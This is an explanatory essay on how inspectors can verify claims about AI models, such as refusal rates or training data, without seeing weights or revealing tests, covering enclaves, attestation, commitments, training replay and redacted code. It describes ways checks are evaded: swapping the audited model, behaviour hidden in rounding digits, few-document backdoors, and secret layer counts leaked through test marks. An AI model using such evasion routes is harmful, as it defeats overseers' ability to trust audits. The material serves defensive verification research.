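# Proving compliance to an inspector while keeping model weights and training data secret

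## The two-sided problem, and how enclaves and attestation work

Companies that build large AI models make claims about them, such as that a model refuses dangerous requests, scored below some threshold on a test, or was trained without certain data. To check such a claim, an outsider would normally ask to see the model's weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that together make up the model), its training data and its code, but the company has strong reasons to keep these secret. Confidential verification is the attempt to check the claim without revealing them to the outsider. The literature often calls the two sides "prover" and "verifier". Plainer names are the developer, who owns the model and has to prove something about it, and the inspector, who needs convincing and may be an auditor, a regulator or another state. The main proposal is to run the inspector's check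 on the developer's private files inside an enclave, a sealed part of a computer that even the machine's operator should not be able to read or alter. Only an agreed result leaves the enclave.

Suppose a developer makes two claims about a model it sells: (a) the model gives harmful answers to fewer than 5% of 1,000 questions that the developer has never seen, and (b) its training data included no document from a certain list, such as a publisher's catalogue. Checking (a) means asking the questions and counting the harmful answers, and checking (b) means searching the data. Both checks have to run on a machine, and each side has reason to distrust a machine that the other controls.

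New laws are one reason for the present interest in this problem. On July 6, 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). New York's earlier law requires a single audit, when a developer grows large enough to qualify, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Senate Bill 315) applies the audit requirement from January 1, 2028 to companies with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The auditor gets access to all the material it reasonably needs, but the developer may forbid it to take notes or copies and may require it to read everything on the premises.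 Legislators amended the bill to clarify the protocols for proprietary information after Anthropic, Senate Republicans and others raised concerns about the bill, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. These protections cover only the developer's information. The audit clause gives the auditor no right to keep its methods from the developer, and the report it gives the developer must describe them.

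Rival states face a harsher form of the same problem. A government may refuse to limit its own AI work unless it can confirm that others are limiting theirs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits that confirmation into two jobs: checking that large computing clusters are used as their owners declare, and checking that nobody has undeclared clusters. Claims (a) and (b) belong to the first job. AI safety researchers now treat secure infrastructure for outside evaluation as a research priority in its own right.

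### What each side fears

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) shows that a developer may want to hide much more than its weights. Weights that cost tens of millions of dollars to train are worth stealing, but so are designs and training methods. By one estimate the paper cites, architectural progress halves the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Training data is expensive to assemble and can contain private or illegal material. Some developers may also prefer to keep it secret because secrecy shields them from copyright claims, a motive that conflicts with claim (b). Information can also leak indirectly. If an interface returns the model's probabilities for each possible next word, the inspector gets steadier statistics, but a careful outsider can use the same probabilities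 to work out internal dimensions of the model, a risk described in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026).

The inspector worries that the developer will cheat, which it can do in several ways. It can submit one version of the model for testing and sell another. Bucknall and colleagues see a standing temptation to do this, since the version customers like best may not be the one that does best in an audit. The developer can also fake the run, because whoever operates a computer can pretend to execute one program while executing another and send back invented results. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), which reports a pilot test of a proprietary Google model using hidden questions, calls protection against this "veracity". Finally, a developer that knows what the test is can prepare for it.

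Volkswagen's software used the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure to recognise the federal emissions test, and weakened the cars' emission controls whenever no test was going on. Bucknall and colleagues point out that an AI developer would not need anything so elaborate, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout. A test can also be compromised by accident, because questions that pass through a developer's servers can end up in the next round of training data. Trask and colleagues cite a study of 31 models that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of them. Questions about weapons or hacking can also be dangerous in themselves, which gives the inspector another reason to keep them secret.

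Bucknall and colleagues describe the deadlock in set notation. P_D is the information the developer wants to keep private, and R_I is the information the inspector requires from the developer. Likewise, P_I is what the inspector wants to keep private, and R_D is what the developer requires from the inspector. If P_D ∩ R_I is not empty, there is a privacy problem, and if P_I ∩ R_D is not empty either, the problem is mutual. The second overlap can arise even though a developer seldom needs the inspector's test questions for their own sake. The developer wants assurance that the inspector is staying within agreed bounds and is not, for instance, secretly extracting the weights, and the obvious way to get that assurance is to watch the tests, which exposes the questions.

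A satisfactory check therefore has to meet three requirements:

1. The result is true of the model or data that the claim is about.
2. The developer's assets stay secret from the inspector.
3. The inspector's test stays secret from the developer.

Any two of these are much easier to achieve than all three. If the developer loads a more cautious version of its model into a sealed machine and the inspector then enters 1,000 questions, the weights and questions can both stay secret while the program correctly counts 31 harmful answers. But the count is worthless because customers are using a different model.

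If the inspector takes a copy of the right weights and runs the questions on its own computers, the result is accurate and the questions stay secret, but the developer has handed over its most valuable file. Anyone can test an open-weight model this way, because its weights are free to download. For proprietary models, Trask and colleagues know of no case in which an outside evaluator received a frontier model's unencrypted weights to keep a benchmark secret.

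A zero-knowledge proof could in principle provide the remaining combination, a true result and safe weights. It is a cryptographic proof that a statement about secret data is true, and it reveals nothing else about the data. But the two schemes for auditing AI models in this way that Bucknall and colleagues examined both let the developer see the whole audit. The proof would still be valid, but the inspector could not reuse the questions. Ordinary testing through a developer's online interface also exposes the questions, and it provides no proof. For this reason, the makers of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set and held back the fully private one.

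Not everyone accepts that the test should be secret. Anthropic wrote after one outside audit that it could have helped the evaluators find more if it had known their approach, and critics can fairly argue that secrecy prevents scrutiny of the tests' quality. Bucknall and colleagues answer that developers could give evaluators more information and deeper access without seeing the tests, and that an accreditation body could vouch for the evaluators. Their answer seems right for a test meant to catch a developer out, but secrecy does more harm than good when the two sides are looking for flaws together.

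### Inside an enclave

To run a model, a processor normally needs the weights, the question and the answer in unencrypted form. Methods for computing on encrypted data were not mature enough for models of commercial size, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025). On an ordinary computer, whoever administers the machine can therefore read everything in its memory. An enclave, or "trusted execution environment", blocks that access.

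Attestation begins at the factory, where the manufacturer burns unique secret numbers into each chip. The chip uses them to derive a private key for signing and a matching public key. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the public key, so anyone can check whether a signature came from a genuine chip. The rest of the process depends on this setup. If a chip's secrets leak, or the manufacturer mishandles the keys it uses to certify chips, then, as Trask and colleagues put it, the root of trust is broken.

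When an enclave starts, the chip generates another, temporary key, which it uses to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory and destroys when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave encrypts whatever goes to disk. An administrator who copies the memory or pulls out the drive gets unreadable data. The chip also disables breakpoints, traces and similar debugging tools inside the enclave, which would otherwise give an attacker easy access. Large models run mostly on graphics processors, which are separate devices and need protection too. Nvidia's H100 has its own enclave functions. In one arrangement that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, an enclave on the main processor encrypts the weights and the questions again before sending them to the H100, where another enclave decrypts them.

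Protecting the data from being read doesn't show an outsider what the enclave is doing with it, so the chip also has to identify the software. It does this with hashes. A hash is a short number computed from a file so that any change to the file changes the number, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. As the enclave boots, each layer of software hashes the next before passing control to it, from the firmware through the operating system to the application that will run the check. The resulting hashes are the enclave's measurement. The software they cover and the hardware underneath make up the trusted computing base, which is everything that has to behave correctly for the guarantees to hold, since a flaw in any layer can undermine the others.

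The chip then writes the measurement into a report and signs it. Producing and checking this report is called attestation. A dishonest host cannot forge the signature, but it could save a genuine report from a day when the machine was running the right software and present it again later. To prevent this, the inspector sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before, and accepts only a report that contains it. The host could also obtain a fresh report from an honest enclave but route the inspector's connection to another machine. To prevent this, the enclave generates a new pair of session keys at boot and puts the public key in the report, so that only that enclave can decrypt what the inspector encrypts with it.

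For claim (a), the exchange might go as follows. The developer and the inspector agree on a small program that takes in a model and a set of questions, counts the harmful answers, outputs whether there were fewer than 50, and erases everything. Someone starts an enclave containing this program on a computer that may belong to either of them or to a cloud company. Each side sends a nonce, checks the signature on the report that comes back, and compares the measurement with the one it expects. If the measurements match, the developer encrypts its weights to the enclave's key, and the inspector does the same with its questions. The enclave then runs the program and outputs the result.

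This account does not yet explain where the expected measurement comes from. A matching hash shows only that the enclave is running some fixed program, not what that program does. Reproducible builds link the hash to source code that people can read. If the programmers publish the source and arrange the compilation so that it gives exactly the same output every time, bit for bit, anyone can compile the program and check whether the hash agrees. An inspector without the skill to do this can rely on someone else who has done it, since one honest person who rebuilds the software and publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution. People still have to read the source. Trask and colleagues give the example of an enclave that runs a remote-login service and has no firewall. Its report is genuine and its measurement is correct, but an administrator can log in afterwards and change the program.

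Outsiders also cannot rebuild the very lowest layers, the microcode and the firmware of the chip's security processor, because the manufacturers keep them closed. Trask and colleagues point out that the version numbers of these layers enter into the key that signs the report, so the inspector can refuse old versions with known holes. The layers are also the same for every customer, so a cloud operator cannot target one victim with a doctored copy. This argument is good against a cloud operator but weaker against the manufacturer, or a government with a hold over the manufacturer. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) rightly treats a valid report only as evidence, whose strength depends on how well the maker built the enclave, how current the list of approved measurements is, and how far one trusts the maker's signing system.

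In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a working prototype for a developer and an auditor who do not trust each other. Their enclave hashes the model, the audit program and the test data, runs the test, and signs a report that ties those hashes to the score. The report can go into a public log without exposing any of the secret files. The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro enclaves without a graphics processor, so they had to compress their model, the small Llama-3.1-8B, to 4-bit numbers. It produced 1.84 tokens (word fragments) a second, against 202 for the uncompressed model on a graphics card, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12. The compressed model still cost $2.61 on an ordinary processor with no enclave, so much of the gap is not due to the enclave. For an enclave on an H100 graphics card, Trask and colleagues give an overhead of less than 5%,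 though that figure comes from Nvidia, which makes the card. Speed is therefore probably not the obstacle for a model that fits on one H100. Trask and colleagues list support for models that need many cards at once as future work.

### One report, two uses

Cloud companies built this technology for customers who want to rent a computer without letting the host read their files. The customer checks the attestation report to find out whether the host can see her data. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes adapting the same components to oversight, so that a regulator learns nothing directly about the model and the operator of the hardware learns nothing directly about the tests.

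An inspector uses the same report to check whether what the host says is true. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes attestation as proof, for someone who cannot inspect the machine, that a program is running as expected. If the protection fails in the customer's case, a secret gets out, whereas an inspector would believe something false and might clear a dangerous model for release.

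The incentives also differ, and this matters more than the cryptography. According to Trask and colleagues, the host and the chip manufacturer would have to collude in order to cheat, so a user who thinks collusion unlikely can be confident in the guarantee. A cloud company with thousands of customers has little to gain from spying on one of them and a lot to lose. But when an inspector is checking a developer's claims, the developer may own the machine. A developer that fails on claim (a) might lose a product launch, and a state caught breaking a treaty would lose more. Sometimes the party being inspected even supplies part of the checking, as when Google's own services verified the attestation reports in the test of Google's model. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), enclaves were designed to protect against attackers who control the other software on the machine, not against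 an owner who can open the case. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates enclaves on AI chips as still needing research before regulators or treaty bodies can depend on them.

Even with flawless hardware, a report covers only what went into the enclave. For claim (a), it can show that a particular file of weights gave fewer than 50 harmful answers to the inspector's questions, but not that this file is the model on sale. For claim (b), the search program can run as agreed and correctly find no listed documents because the developer removed them from the data set before the search.

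## Making sure the checked model and data are the real ones

An attestation report describes what a program did to the files it received, but the developer chooses those files. The developer could load a safer model than the one it sells, or a dataset from which it has deleted the publisher's catalogue. A better enclave would not prevent this, because the enclave would already be working correctly.

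The inspector still needs to link the tested weights to the answers that customers receive and to the data that produced the weights. The first link is much easier to make.

### Fixing a file without showing it

Both links start with a commitment, a published hash that fixes the contents of a secret file. Before the test, the developer draws a long random number r, called a salt, and publishes c = H(r ‖ W), where H is the hash function, W is the weights, and ‖ joins two strings end to end. The developer later loads W and r into the enclave, which recomputes the hash and stops if the result differs from c, so the developer has to test the weights it committed to.

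With a salt r of 256 random bits, nobody can test a guess about the committed file without knowing r. Without a salt, anyone who holds a file could hash it and compare the result with the published hash. Nobody will guess the weights of a new frontier model, but a rival could hash every open-weight model and discover that an expensive product is one of them under a new name. Plain hashes would also reveal that two products share the same weights. However, two commitments to the same weights under different salts look unrelated, so the enclave that tests the model and the machine that serves it have to check against the same published value.

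If a developer commits to a dataset with a Merkle tree, an inspector can check one document without hashing all of them, as a single hash of the dataset would require. The developer hashes each document with its own salt, then combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating until one hash, the root, remains. It then publishes the root. With 1,048,576 documents (2²⁰), this takes 20 rounds of pairing. To open one document, the developer gives the inspector the document, its salt and the 20 neighbouring hashes on the path to the root, which total 640 bytes if each hash is 32 bytes. The inspector recomputes the path and checks that it ends at the published root. Salts matter more here than they do for weights, because a publisher has its own articles and could otherwise hash them and compare the results with any document hash that was revealed.

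Opening documents proves that they are in the dataset, but it can't establish claim (b), which is about absence. If the tree is sorted by hash, a short proof can show that a particular hash is missing. But changing one comma in a document changes its hash, so a missing hash proves very little about whether the text is absent. The enclave therefore has to take in the whole dataset, rebuild the tree, and confirm the root before running the search.

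Commitments and results belong in a public log that lets people add entries but not remove them. Without this log, a developer could show one commitment to the inspector and another to its customers, or test ten versions of a model and report only the one that passed.

### From the audited model to the customer's answer

Schnabl and colleagues make the forward link by also running the model in an enclave when it serves customers. In each of their design's three protocols, the developer checks a fresh enclave's report and then encrypts the weights to that enclave's key.

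The "prepare" protocol makes a smaller copy of the model for enclaves that cannot hold the full one. An enclave decrypts the full model and quantizes it, storing each weight with fewer bits. It then hashes both versions, encrypts the smaller one and returns it to the developer, and publishes a signed statement, listing both hashes, that the smaller version came from the full one.

In the "audit" protocol, the developer encrypts its model to the enclave, and the auditor does the same with its code and questions. The enclave runs the auditor's code in a sandbox, which prevents the code and the model from interfering with the rest of the enclave. It then publishes a single overall result, R, with a signed report on the hashes of the model and the test. The text describes R as bound to these hashes, but in the published pseudocode the signature covers the hashes and not R. A real system would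 have to sign R too, or somebody could attach a different score.

Under the "inference" protocol, a new enclave fetches the earlier reports from the log and includes them in its own report. The developer loads a model, and the enclave shuts down if the model's hash does not match those reports. After checking all this, a customer sends an encrypted question and receives the answer with a signature that covers the hash of the model, the question, the answer and R.

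For claim (a), a customer could thus confirm that her answer came from the same weights that gave fewer than 50 harmful answers in the test. If the answer explains how to make a nerve agent, she can give the signed exchange to a regulator, and the developer cannot claim that the audited model would never have produced it.

The link holds only for customers who reach the model through such an enclave. A developer could serve everyone else from ordinary machines with any weights it liked. The link also covers only one exact file, because changing a single weight changes the hash. A developer that updates its model every few weeks therefore needs a new audit each time. In the prototype's toxicity test, the audit code put an instruction to be a helpful assistant before each message, whereas a commercial product would have its own, probably longer, instructions. For the score to apply to the product,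 the developer has to commit to the product's instructions along with the weights.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) also conclude that, for treaties between states, the code and weights inside the enclave must be the same during the evaluation as in deployment or training. They add that existing AI chips may not be secure enough to guarantee this against a well-resourced state.

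### A compressed copy as a stand-in

Schnabl and colleagues ran 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks through their prototype, which used a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.1-8B. The benchmarks were MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), XSum (news articles to summarise) and ToxicChat (user messages, some meant to provoke toxic replies). They reported that the enclave cost 21.7 times as much as a graphics card, but this figure matches their price for a processor without an enclave. Their prices give a ratio of about 48 when the enclave is included.

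Whether the prototype tested the right thing is a harder question than cost. Schnabl and colleagues argue that the "prepare" protocol lets a developer sell the full model while convincing others that an audit of the compressed copy is a valid approximation, but their results support this claim only weakly.

On MMLU, the 4-bit model in the enclave answered 51.4% of the questions correctly, against 58.9% for the 16-bit model on the graphics card. Some of that gap is noise, since the same 4-bit model scored 52.6% and 48.6% in two runs without an enclave. The graphics-card run also allowed the model a different length of text. The enclave model's summaries were less similar to the reference texts, scoring 0.47 against 0.58. The rate of toxic answers, the measure closest to claim (a), was nearly the same, at 2.4% in the enclave and 2.6% on the graphics card.

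In a separate comparison outside the enclave, with prompts and settings held constant, copies of the model compressed to 2, 4 and 8 bits gave 10, 12 and 11 toxic answers in 500. Schnabl and colleagues take this as a sign that compression may have little effect on toxicity. But 12 cases in 500 are compatible with a true rate between about 1.4% and 4.1%, and the comparison did not include the 16-bit model. An inspector might accept that uncertainty if the limit is 5%, as in claim (a), but not if it is 3%.

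These experiments also used a model whose developer was not trying to cheat. A developer who knows how the enclave will round the weights could try to train a full model whose bad behaviour depends on the digits that rounding removes. The signed statement from the "prepare" protocol would still be true, because it shows only that the copy came from the original. Testing the file that customers will use is safer. To make that possible, the developer can either sell the compressed copy or run the full model in an enclave on a graphics card, which Schnabl and colleagues expect to work for Llama.

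### From the weights back to the data

A Merkle root fixes a dataset but does not connect it to any model. To make that connection, the inspector needs a record of the training itself. Training is a long series of small updates. At step i, the program takes the current weights θᵢ, some running averages sᵢ that the training method keeps, and a batch of data dᵢ, and computes

(θᵢ₊₁, sᵢ₊₁) = f(θᵢ, sᵢ, dᵢ).

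The developer commits to the program f, the order of the batches, and a series of checkpoints, which are saved copies of θ and s. The inspector then picks a random stretch of the training. An enclave loads the checkpoint at the start of that stretch and the batches listed in the record, reruns f, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Each document in the batches must open correctly against the Merkle root, and the final checkpoint must match the weights the developer committed to for claim (a).

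Suppose the developer used the publisher's catalogue in 1% of the steps and recorded other documents in its place. Replaying any of those steps would give the wrong weights, and a random sample of 300 steps would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. But claim (b) is that the data included *no* listed document, so a single listed document in one batch makes it false, and an inspector who replays 1% of the steps has only a 1% chance of catching it. Sampling can support a claim that the catalogue played no large part in training, but verifying claim (b) requires replaying every step.

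The idea goes back to proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues published in 2021. As *OVIG* (2026) describes it, the developer records batch numbers and intermediate states so that a verifier can replay selected updates. Proof-of-training-data, which Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed in 2023, relies on a statistical sign instead. A model briefly fits data unusually well just after training on it, so its checkpoints should show traces of the declared data in roughly the declared order.

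Liu and Sharma object in *Training Witnesses* (2026) that such traces are evidence that the model was trained on the declared data, but not that it was trained on nothing else. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues criticise both methods on similar grounds in *OPEN-1B* (2026), because a handful of documents can be enough to plant a backdoor in a model and a probabilistic check may miss them. Both teams offer replacements of their own, but the objection is sound and applies directly to claim (b).

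Later systems are mostly designed to make replay less computationally demanding or stricter. *ReplayAudit* (2026) studies whether sealed rankings of the training steps, by error and by size of update, can show an auditor which steps are most worth replaying. It also describes AFTUNE, which combines enclaves with recomputation of sampled steps.

Liu and Sharma add a record to a chain of hashes at every training update, so nobody can later alter one record without breaking the rest. Hashing billions of weights at each step would be slow, so they first project the weights onto a small fixed set of directions and hash the projection. Their system also replays 1% of the training steps. A change that leaves the projection intact has to alter many weights at once, which makes it easier to catch in a replay. For a model with 2 billion parameters on two graphics cards, training took at most 19% longer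 with the system. In experiments, it caught nearly all data substitutions that were large enough to poison a model.

That speed depends on running the checking program on the developer's own machine, and on the strong assumption that scrambling the program's code stops the developer from copying, altering or imitating it. Scrambled code seems a weak defence against a company with good engineers, let alone a state. Liu and Sharma also offer a cryptographic alternative, but the timings don't cover it.

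Secrecy also remains a problem. Donaghy and colleagues publish everything, *ReplayAudit* assumes the auditor may see the states it replays, and the data queries in *Training Witnesses* assume the inspector has at least the final weights. For a secret model, an enclave would have to replay the training steps and release only whether they matched.

Even a perfect replay does not verify the starting point or the program. If the "random" initial weights came from a model already trained on the catalogue, every later step would still pass the check. Liu and Sharma therefore assume that the verifier knows the starting state. The code and data also need separate inspection. Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to fool partial replays as an open research problem.

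### Rounding errors and the price of exact replay

A practical difficulty with replay is that computers running the same program on the same data often get slightly different results. They store numbers with limited precision and round after each operation, so the order of additions matters. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 16-bit numbers. Adding 65504 and −65504 and then 1 gives 1. Adding −65504 and 1 first gives −65503, which the format cannot represent, so it is rounded to −65504 and the total is 0. Graphics cards split long sums into thousands of parts, and different cards split them differently. In another of its examples, one short multiplication comes out as 0 on Nvidia's L40S and as 0.0020 on its A100.

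Such differences accumulate over a long training run, so even an honest replay ends with different weights. The inspector could accept results that are close enough, but then an operator could cheat within the tolerance. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, describes how a dishonest operator could hide messages in the small variations of a model's output, or run extra work on a monitored machine and blame the discrepancies on rounding. If the arithmetic is exactly reproducible, verification becomes what *EigenAI* (2026) calls "a simple equality check".

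Sources disagree about how much making results exactly reproducible slows a system down, and the answer differs between inference (running a finished model) and training. An inference server handles many customers' requests in one batch, and the batch size changes how the card splits its sums. According to Cankaya, Thinking Machines Lab wrote software that gives the same answer at any batch size and lost about 20% of its throughput, while DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for similar software in its V4 model. *EigenAI* requires operators to fix the exact driver versions and switch off several features that make cards faster.

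Cankaya argues that none of this is necessary. In his experiments with unmodified inference software, repeated runs gave bit-identical results as long as the type of card, the software versions, the number format, the division of work between cards and the batch size stayed the same. The content of other customers' requests in the batch made no difference. A developer would therefore need to log one extra whole number, the batch size, for each pass through the model. The exceptions were some compressed models whose software let parallel parts of the card add to a total in whatever order they finished.

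Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the cards' rounding on an ordinary processor. Its results matched all 71 million intermediate numbers he compared from the attention part of a small model, Qwen3-4B. Badash and colleagues had already reproduced large matrix multiplications from three generations of Nvidia cards in this way, without changing the software on the cards. Neither project has imitated one of the largest commercial models, and both used only Nvidia hardware. For inference, though, the evidence suggests that exact replay can place very little burden on the developer.

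This is another way to make the forward link for claim (a) without serving every customer from an enclave. The developer logs the model's answers, the inspector picks some at random, and an enclave reruns the questions on the committed weights. If the new answers match the logged ones bit for bit, the logged answers came from the audited model. The inspector still needs some assurance that the log contains what customers received.

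The slowdown looks much larger for training. Donaghy and colleagues trained Open-1B, a model of 1.6 billion parameters, so that anyone can replay any step on a single consumer machine and get the same bits, whether it has an Nvidia card, an Apple chip or only an ordinary processor. They fixed the order of every sum and every document, and held every platform to the limits of the least capable one. They estimate that this takes about five times as long as optimised training, but that excludes hashing the model's state at every step, which the real run included. With hashing, their figures for six machines (1,136,000 tokens a second for optimised training against 169,400) imply about 6.7 times as long. They also saved time by training with 8-bit numbers. In the usual 16-bit format, training took about 8.8 times as long even without hashing.

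Much of this overhead comes from requiring reproducibility, which an inspector with an enclave may not need. Donaghy and colleagues distinguish reproducibility, where different kinds of machine agree, from determinism, where the same machine gives the same result twice. They needed reproducibility because they wanted volunteers to divide up the steps of the run and check all of them. An enclave in the developer's own data centre could use the same type of card as the original run, so determinism might be enough. That would reduce the overhead, but it is unclear by how much. Cankaya did not test training, and he notes that the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights, often does additions in an unpredictable order. Deterministic alternatives exist, and he reports that frontier developers already prefer them because they make training more stable. The 1.19 figure from *Training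 Witnesses* shows that a sampled check can add little overhead, but it was measured on only two cards, and the system could do its copying while they waited for each other. A fivefold overhead would rule out exact replay for any commercial training run, so a measurement on a large cluster matters more than further work on small models.

### Runs that nobody declared

Commitments and replay can check only what the developer has put on record. Suppose the developer of the model in claim (b) secretly trains a second model on the publisher's catalogue and has it write several million pages of paraphrase. The developer adds these pages to the official dataset, commits to the dataset, and trains the official model honestly. Every document opens against the root, every step replays to the last bit, and the search finds none of the listed documents. Claim (b) is literally true, but the publisher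 would still object to the model being trained on paraphrases of its catalogue.

Baker and colleagues distinguish declared from undeclared computing, and the secret model falls under the latter. For undeclared computing, the inspector has to confirm that known data centres have no unexplained activity and that no hidden data centres exist.

If the inspector knows which data centres the owner uses, the owner can account for its chips' time. The owner registers what the chips have been doing, the inspector confirms entries by replaying parts of the work, and the owner then argues that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. A cluster of 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If confirmed work accounts for 6.9 million, the remaining 300,000 would allow about 4 × 10²³ operations on H100-class cards running at 40% of their peak speed. That is less than half a percent of the 10²⁶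 operations in the Illinois law, so the owner cannot have trained another model of that size in that time. But training an existing model of 100 billion parameters on a catalogue of a billion tokens would take only about 400 chip-hours, so this accounting would not reveal the fraud against the publisher.

The accounts also have to reflect how long the work should have taken, or an owner could report more hours than the work needs and use the extra hours for something else. Baker and colleagues list estimating that time as another open problem. Scher and Thiergart say replaying the work would be hard to arrange between states, since it requires a data centre that both sides trust.

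Other proposals would monitor the traffic in and out of the servers. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a draft design for agreements between rival states, would record hashes of all this traffic so that the inspector can later demand random samples for examination on the owner's premises. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* would require the owner to show that randomly chosen outputs match what a permitted computation would have produced from the recorded inputs. The more accurately the outputs can be predicted this way, the less room the owner has to hide the results of secret work in them. The secret paraphrases would then have to leave the servers disguised as something else.

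None of these checks work at a data centre the inspector doesn't know about, where the inspector has no cables to tap and nobody has committed to anything. The draft design accepts that this problem comes first, but treats it as out of scope and more political than technical. Because few companies can make the chips, Scher and Thiergart would rather track them from the factory than search for secret data centres. Baker and colleagues would also rely on whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence services.

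## Tests the developer is not allowed to see

A commitment settles which model the inspector is testing. For claim (a), the inspector also has to put 1,000 secret questions to that model on a machine that holds the developer's secret weights. An enclave hides both from the machine's operator, but the inspector and developer also need protection from each other, because any program that can read both the questions and the weights could send the questions to the developer or the weights to the inspector.

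The standard solution is for both sides to read the program beforehand. Trask and colleagues illustrate it with the "millionaires' problem", in which two rich people want to know who has more money without revealing their bank balances. Only the balances are secret, so the code that compares them can be public.

In a test of a commercial AI model, the code can be secret too, and that creates a dilemma:

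1. A party can safely put its secrets into an enclave only if it has read the code that will run there.
2. The inspector's test may include code that would show the developer how to pass, so the developer must not read it.
3. The developer's inference code, which computes answers from the weights, contains trade secrets, so the inspector must not read it.
4. Each side therefore has to leave its secrets with code it has not read, or there is no test.

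*In Enclave Verification of Privacy Compliance* describes the same difficulty for people who send private data to someone else's secret program, which neither they nor a third party they trust can read.

The simplest solution would be a trusted reader, a firm that reads both sides' code in confidence and vouches for it. An auditor and a company might agree on such a firm, but rival states probably would not. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, consider it extremely difficult to find an institution that every major power would trust. They would instead seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor of open design, which would act as the third party. It could confirm that a model scored below some limit without revealing the model. But the test and the inference code would still have to run inside that enclosure,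 and neither side could read the other's code. The remaining solutions don't use a trusted reader, and each depends on rejecting one of the premises.

### Secret questions, open program

Premise 2 is often false. For claim (a), the list of questions is secret, but the developer can read the program that asks them and counts the harmful answers, and can confirm that it outputs only whether the count was below 50.

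This works well for a multiple-choice exam, where marking means comparing letters. Claim (a) is harder because the marking has to identify which answers are harmful. If the program searches for certain chemical names and the developer can read them, the developer can train the model to describe the same chemicals in other words. The inspector can prevent this by supplying the names as secret data along with the questions, and can do the same with the weights of a second model that marks the answers. But some tests depend on a strategy that is difficult to write down as a list, such as how to follow up when the model refuses.

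Premise 3 is harder to escape, because open inference code reveals the model's architecture. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 rehearsal in which this happened. Staff from Anthropic, the UK's AI Safety Institute and OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes privacy software, took part. In place of real secrets, they used GPT-2, an old model with public weights, for Anthropic's models and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, for the institute's questions. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud and combined an AMD processor with an Nvidia H100.

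Each side first published a mock version of its files, with the right format but invented contents, so that a researcher could write the test without seeing the originals. The files went to the enclave only after both sides had read and signed all the code. The enclave then ran the test, sent the result to the researcher and shut down.

With everyone on one call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent the other 27 minutes or so preparing and approving a test of five rows. A longer list of questions wouldn't add much time, because the time depends mostly on the code. However, a commercial model's inference code would take far longer to read. The researcher could also see the model's whole architecture. This did not matter for GPT-2, but the participants considered it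 vital to hide the architecture in a realistic test.

### Redacted code

In their account of the Gemini pilot, Trask and colleagues propose a compromise between open and secret code. Programs are built from functions, which are built from smaller functions, and at some depth these are too basic to be trade secrets. A language model's inference code can be little more than a long series of calls to PyTorch or JAX, two public libraries that carry out the model's arithmetic. The secret part is which operations the developer calls and in what order.

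The developer can show the inspector most of its code and black out the sensitive lines. A tool called syft-restrict confirms that the hidden lines call only functions on an agreed allow-list. The list might include a function that adds two arrays of numbers, but not one that opens a network connection or writes data where other software could send it out. The inspector then knows the hidden lines cannot send its questions anywhere, although it does not know what they compute. The tool has to be strict because a Python program can build a function's name while it runs and then call that function.

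This protects the inspector's questions well, partly because only the inspector receives the result. Hidden inference code could leak the questions only by getting them to the developer, and it has no direct way to do that if it also cannot use the network.

Trask and colleagues would also let the inspector black out parts of its test code, subject to a separate allow-list. The developer's secrets are less safe under this arrangement, because the hidden code helps determine the result that the inspector receives.

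Suppose the agreed result for claim (a) is a list of 1,000 marks, one for each question, and the developer's model has 48 layers, a number the developer keeps secret. The hidden code marks the first 994 answers as agreed. It then looks up the number of layers and writes it in binary, 110000, by marking the last six answers "harmful" twice and then "harmless" four times. The code has not used the network, the list looks like any other, and the total is off by at most six, but an inspector who knows the trick can read off the number. Code can leak more this way through a larger result, and very little through a single "pass" or "fail".

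Trask and colleagues partly anticipate this by requiring the functions on the inspector's list to be "non-ip-leaking" and unable to call the network. They do not explain which functions qualify, and any list of functions seems unlikely to be enough, because a program that is allowed to use addition to count answers could also leak a secret by adding a weight to the total.

### Keeping the test code away from the weights

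The trick with the 48 layers works only if the test code can look inside the model. To prevent this, Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides approve a host program that runs the model for the inspector's test without giving the test access to individual weights. The test code sends the host program a question and gets back an answer, much as an ordinary customer would. It can still hide information in the marks, but only what it could get from the model's answers.

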